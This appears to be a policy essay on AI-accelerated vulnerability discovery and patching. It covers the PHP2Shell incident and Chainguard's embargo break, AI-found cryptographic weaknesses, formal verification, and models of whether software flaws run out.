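A well-organised developer can fix security bugs much faster with a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and better ways of directing it and discarding false reports. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them, which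 matters more to defenders.

According to Martin, the NCSC's chief executive said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Each fix helps people who install it, but it also gives attackers another clue to use against people who don't. Organisations that test updates before installing them also have more to test.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that early access does little for the organisations that most need help. Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. Even if given a powerful model, many hospitals, water companies and ports would lack the staff to use it safely on equipment that has to keep running.

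Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting access with a COVID-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained poorly vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. To avoid a similar outcome, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools.

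Mathematical proof offers more lasting protection. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first. A similar effort for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

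Testing can show that a program handled a million inputs correctly, whereas a proof can cover every input of a given kind. If a proof rules out a certain memory error in a library, attackers will never find that error there. But a proof covers only the property and conditions it states. One library's proof, for example, applies only to test programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size. A proof also doesn't protect against a stolen password or a badly chosen setting.

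Britain's Cyber Shield is still mostly a plan. The NCSC will supply a platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers build AI agents to work inside organisations. The £60 million first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Constantin cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, so the first phase would pay for itself if it prevented about 0.4% of one year's losses. That would require organisations to trust the agents to act on live systems.

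### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, defenders had to fix a large part of the web within a few days. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, had existed for more than a decade.

Researchers noticed a bug in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit it then, so PHP's developers left it alone. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that a team at the security company Calif used AI in 2026 to build working attacks, which it reported to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, blames long-standing technical debt. The 2024 decision may have been reasonable for a small team, but it relied on attackers remaining unable to exploit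 the bug.

The foundation announced that it would release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October, so that people could prepare. On the previous Friday, one of the original researchers had told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, that something was coming. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an account by Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, who said that a leading model found the same problem that night when asked simply to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Anyone else who heard the rumour and had a similar model could probably have done the same.

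Chainguard then released its fixed versions more than six hours early, which let attackers study the fixes before most users could update. Lorenc justified this by citing reports that attacks had already begun. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) says Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official fixes. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

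Several websites shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited for a fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked. Many users depended on a package service run by one volunteer, who prepared the updates after the foundation had warned there would be none that day.

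The Internet Archive's response would have been much harder without AI. The site was running old versions of PHP, so its staff used Claude to write fixes for them and used other models to simulate attacks before deploying the fixes. The site was back online within a day. Many smaller sites also run outdated versions of PHP but have nobody who could do this.

Large-scale probing began soon after the fixes came out. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported a wave of successful attacks on real sites, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

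The answer depends on how many of the unpatched servers attackers have broken into. If it is a large share, fast patching prevented a disaster. If most are still untouched, the danger was smaller than it looked, perhaps because the attack was hard to use on ordinary sites. Researchers could find out by examining a random sample of those servers, with their owners' permission. Either way, familiar measures worked in October, but partly because hundreds of skilled people dropped everything else, which they could not do every week.

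### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first, and they are not naming the algorithms or publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

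A weakness in an algorithm can be much worse than one in a program. Programmers can fix a mistake in PHP without changing the rest of it. But if the mathematics behind an encryption method fails, every product that uses the method is vulnerable, even if its code is correct, and the method has to be replaced. Designing and checking a replacement takes years.

In this case, replacements already existed. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. NIST, the US standards agency, spent years choosing methods that should resist such a computer, and published the first standards in 2024. The two companies say their findings don't affect these newer standards. Both now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had intended. On 2 December,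 the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change.

The existing post-quantum standards would be enough if organisations applied them, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, but many have barely started to switch. Some must first find every place they use the old methods, including in equipment that its maker no longer updates. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and might decrypt later.

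How long defenders have is uncertain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British officials agreed the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. If open-weight models are as far behind in mathematics as in hacking, they might be able to repeat the work four to seven months after models this good come out. The two companies could finish by then, but most banks and governments probably could not. The announcement may shorten that time, since other researchers now know there is something to find.

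The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). A pause would give people more time to switch only if nobody else made the same discovery in the meantime.

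Defenders were also lucky that the weaknesses affected something they already planned to replace. Few other parts of the internet have a tested substitute ready. The case therefore supports preparing general remedies in advance, such as designing products so that their owners can easily replace the encryption.

### Whether the flaws run out

Defenders would have less need for long buffers if software eventually had few flaws left to find. In that case, more investment by both sides would help attackers first and defenders later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019).

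They also apply the idea to invasions. If both sides have very few soldiers, the defender can't guard the whole border. Doubling both armies may help the invader, who can send a larger force through a gap. With enough soldiers, the defender can cover the entire border. In software, the gaps are flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not.

The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws assumed that every fix reaches users, and the result changes a great deal if some don't. Suppose each side independently finds a share f of the flaws, and users install fixes for a share s of those that defenders find. Attackers can then use, on average, 100 × f × (1 − s × f) flaws:

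| Share that each side finds | Users install every fix | Users install 80% | Users install half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If users install half the fixes or fewer, more searching for software flaws keeps helping attackers and never starts to favour defenders. The same improvement in AI could therefore make a browser that updates itself much safer and a hospital with old machines much less safe.

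Healey quotes Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber coordinator, who compares the present to a "great cleansing forest fire" of old software. Security improved after the worm era once companies changed how they wrote programs. The 14-year-old flaw in PHP suggests that clearing out old flaws will take a long time, since thousands of people had already worked on that code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off, but sees the strain on security teams in October as a sign that the system was working.

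The main objection is that programmers keep adding new flaws. Chris Wysopal, chief security evangelist at the security company Veracode, said that programmers now create flaws faster than organisations can fix them and that AI has greatly increased the pace of software development (Veracode, 2026). The median organisation in the study fixes about 10% of its flaws each month. If its programmers add 100 flaws a month, its backlog will settle at about 1,000, because it then fixes as many as it adds. If AI doubles both the number of new flaws and the rate of fixing, the backlog stays at 1,000. The backlog shrinks only if AI increases the rate of fixing proportionally more than the number of new flaws.

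Defenders could adapt in time, because developers can use the same models to check new code before releasing it, and proofs can rule out some kinds of mistake altogether. But old equipment that no longer gets updates, such as a hospital scanner, keeps its flaws, and further searching only makes them known to more people. For organisations that can't afford to replace such equipment, the best protection is to disconnect it or put a newer system between it and the network.

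### Counting what remains

Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in a program with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search the program separately. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If that is also its success rate overall, the program has about 200 flaws. The teams have found 140 of them, so about 60 remain. Teams that use similar models tend to find the same flaws, which makes this estimate too low, so the two teams should use models from different companies.

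Repeating the count every few months for old and new code separately would test both the theory and the objection. If the theory is right, the estimate for old code should fall towards zero. If new code stays about as flawed as before, attackers will keep finding ways in even if old code has few flaws left.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast people install fixes. Epoch AI could repeat its Firefox experiment on other software each time a new open-weight model appears, and record how soon the model turns a public fix into an attack. Internet scans could show what share of systems had installed the fix by then. If that share rose from year to year, defenders would be catching up.

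Governments could also test whether helping defenders during a buffer works. The next time a company restricts a powerful model, governments could randomly divide willing hospitals and water companies into three groups. One would get nothing extra, one access to the model, and one both access and an engineer to help. When an open-weight model of similar ability came out, friendly testers would attack all three groups. If only the third group did much better, that would support Ee and Kraprayoon's view that access alone wastes the buffer.
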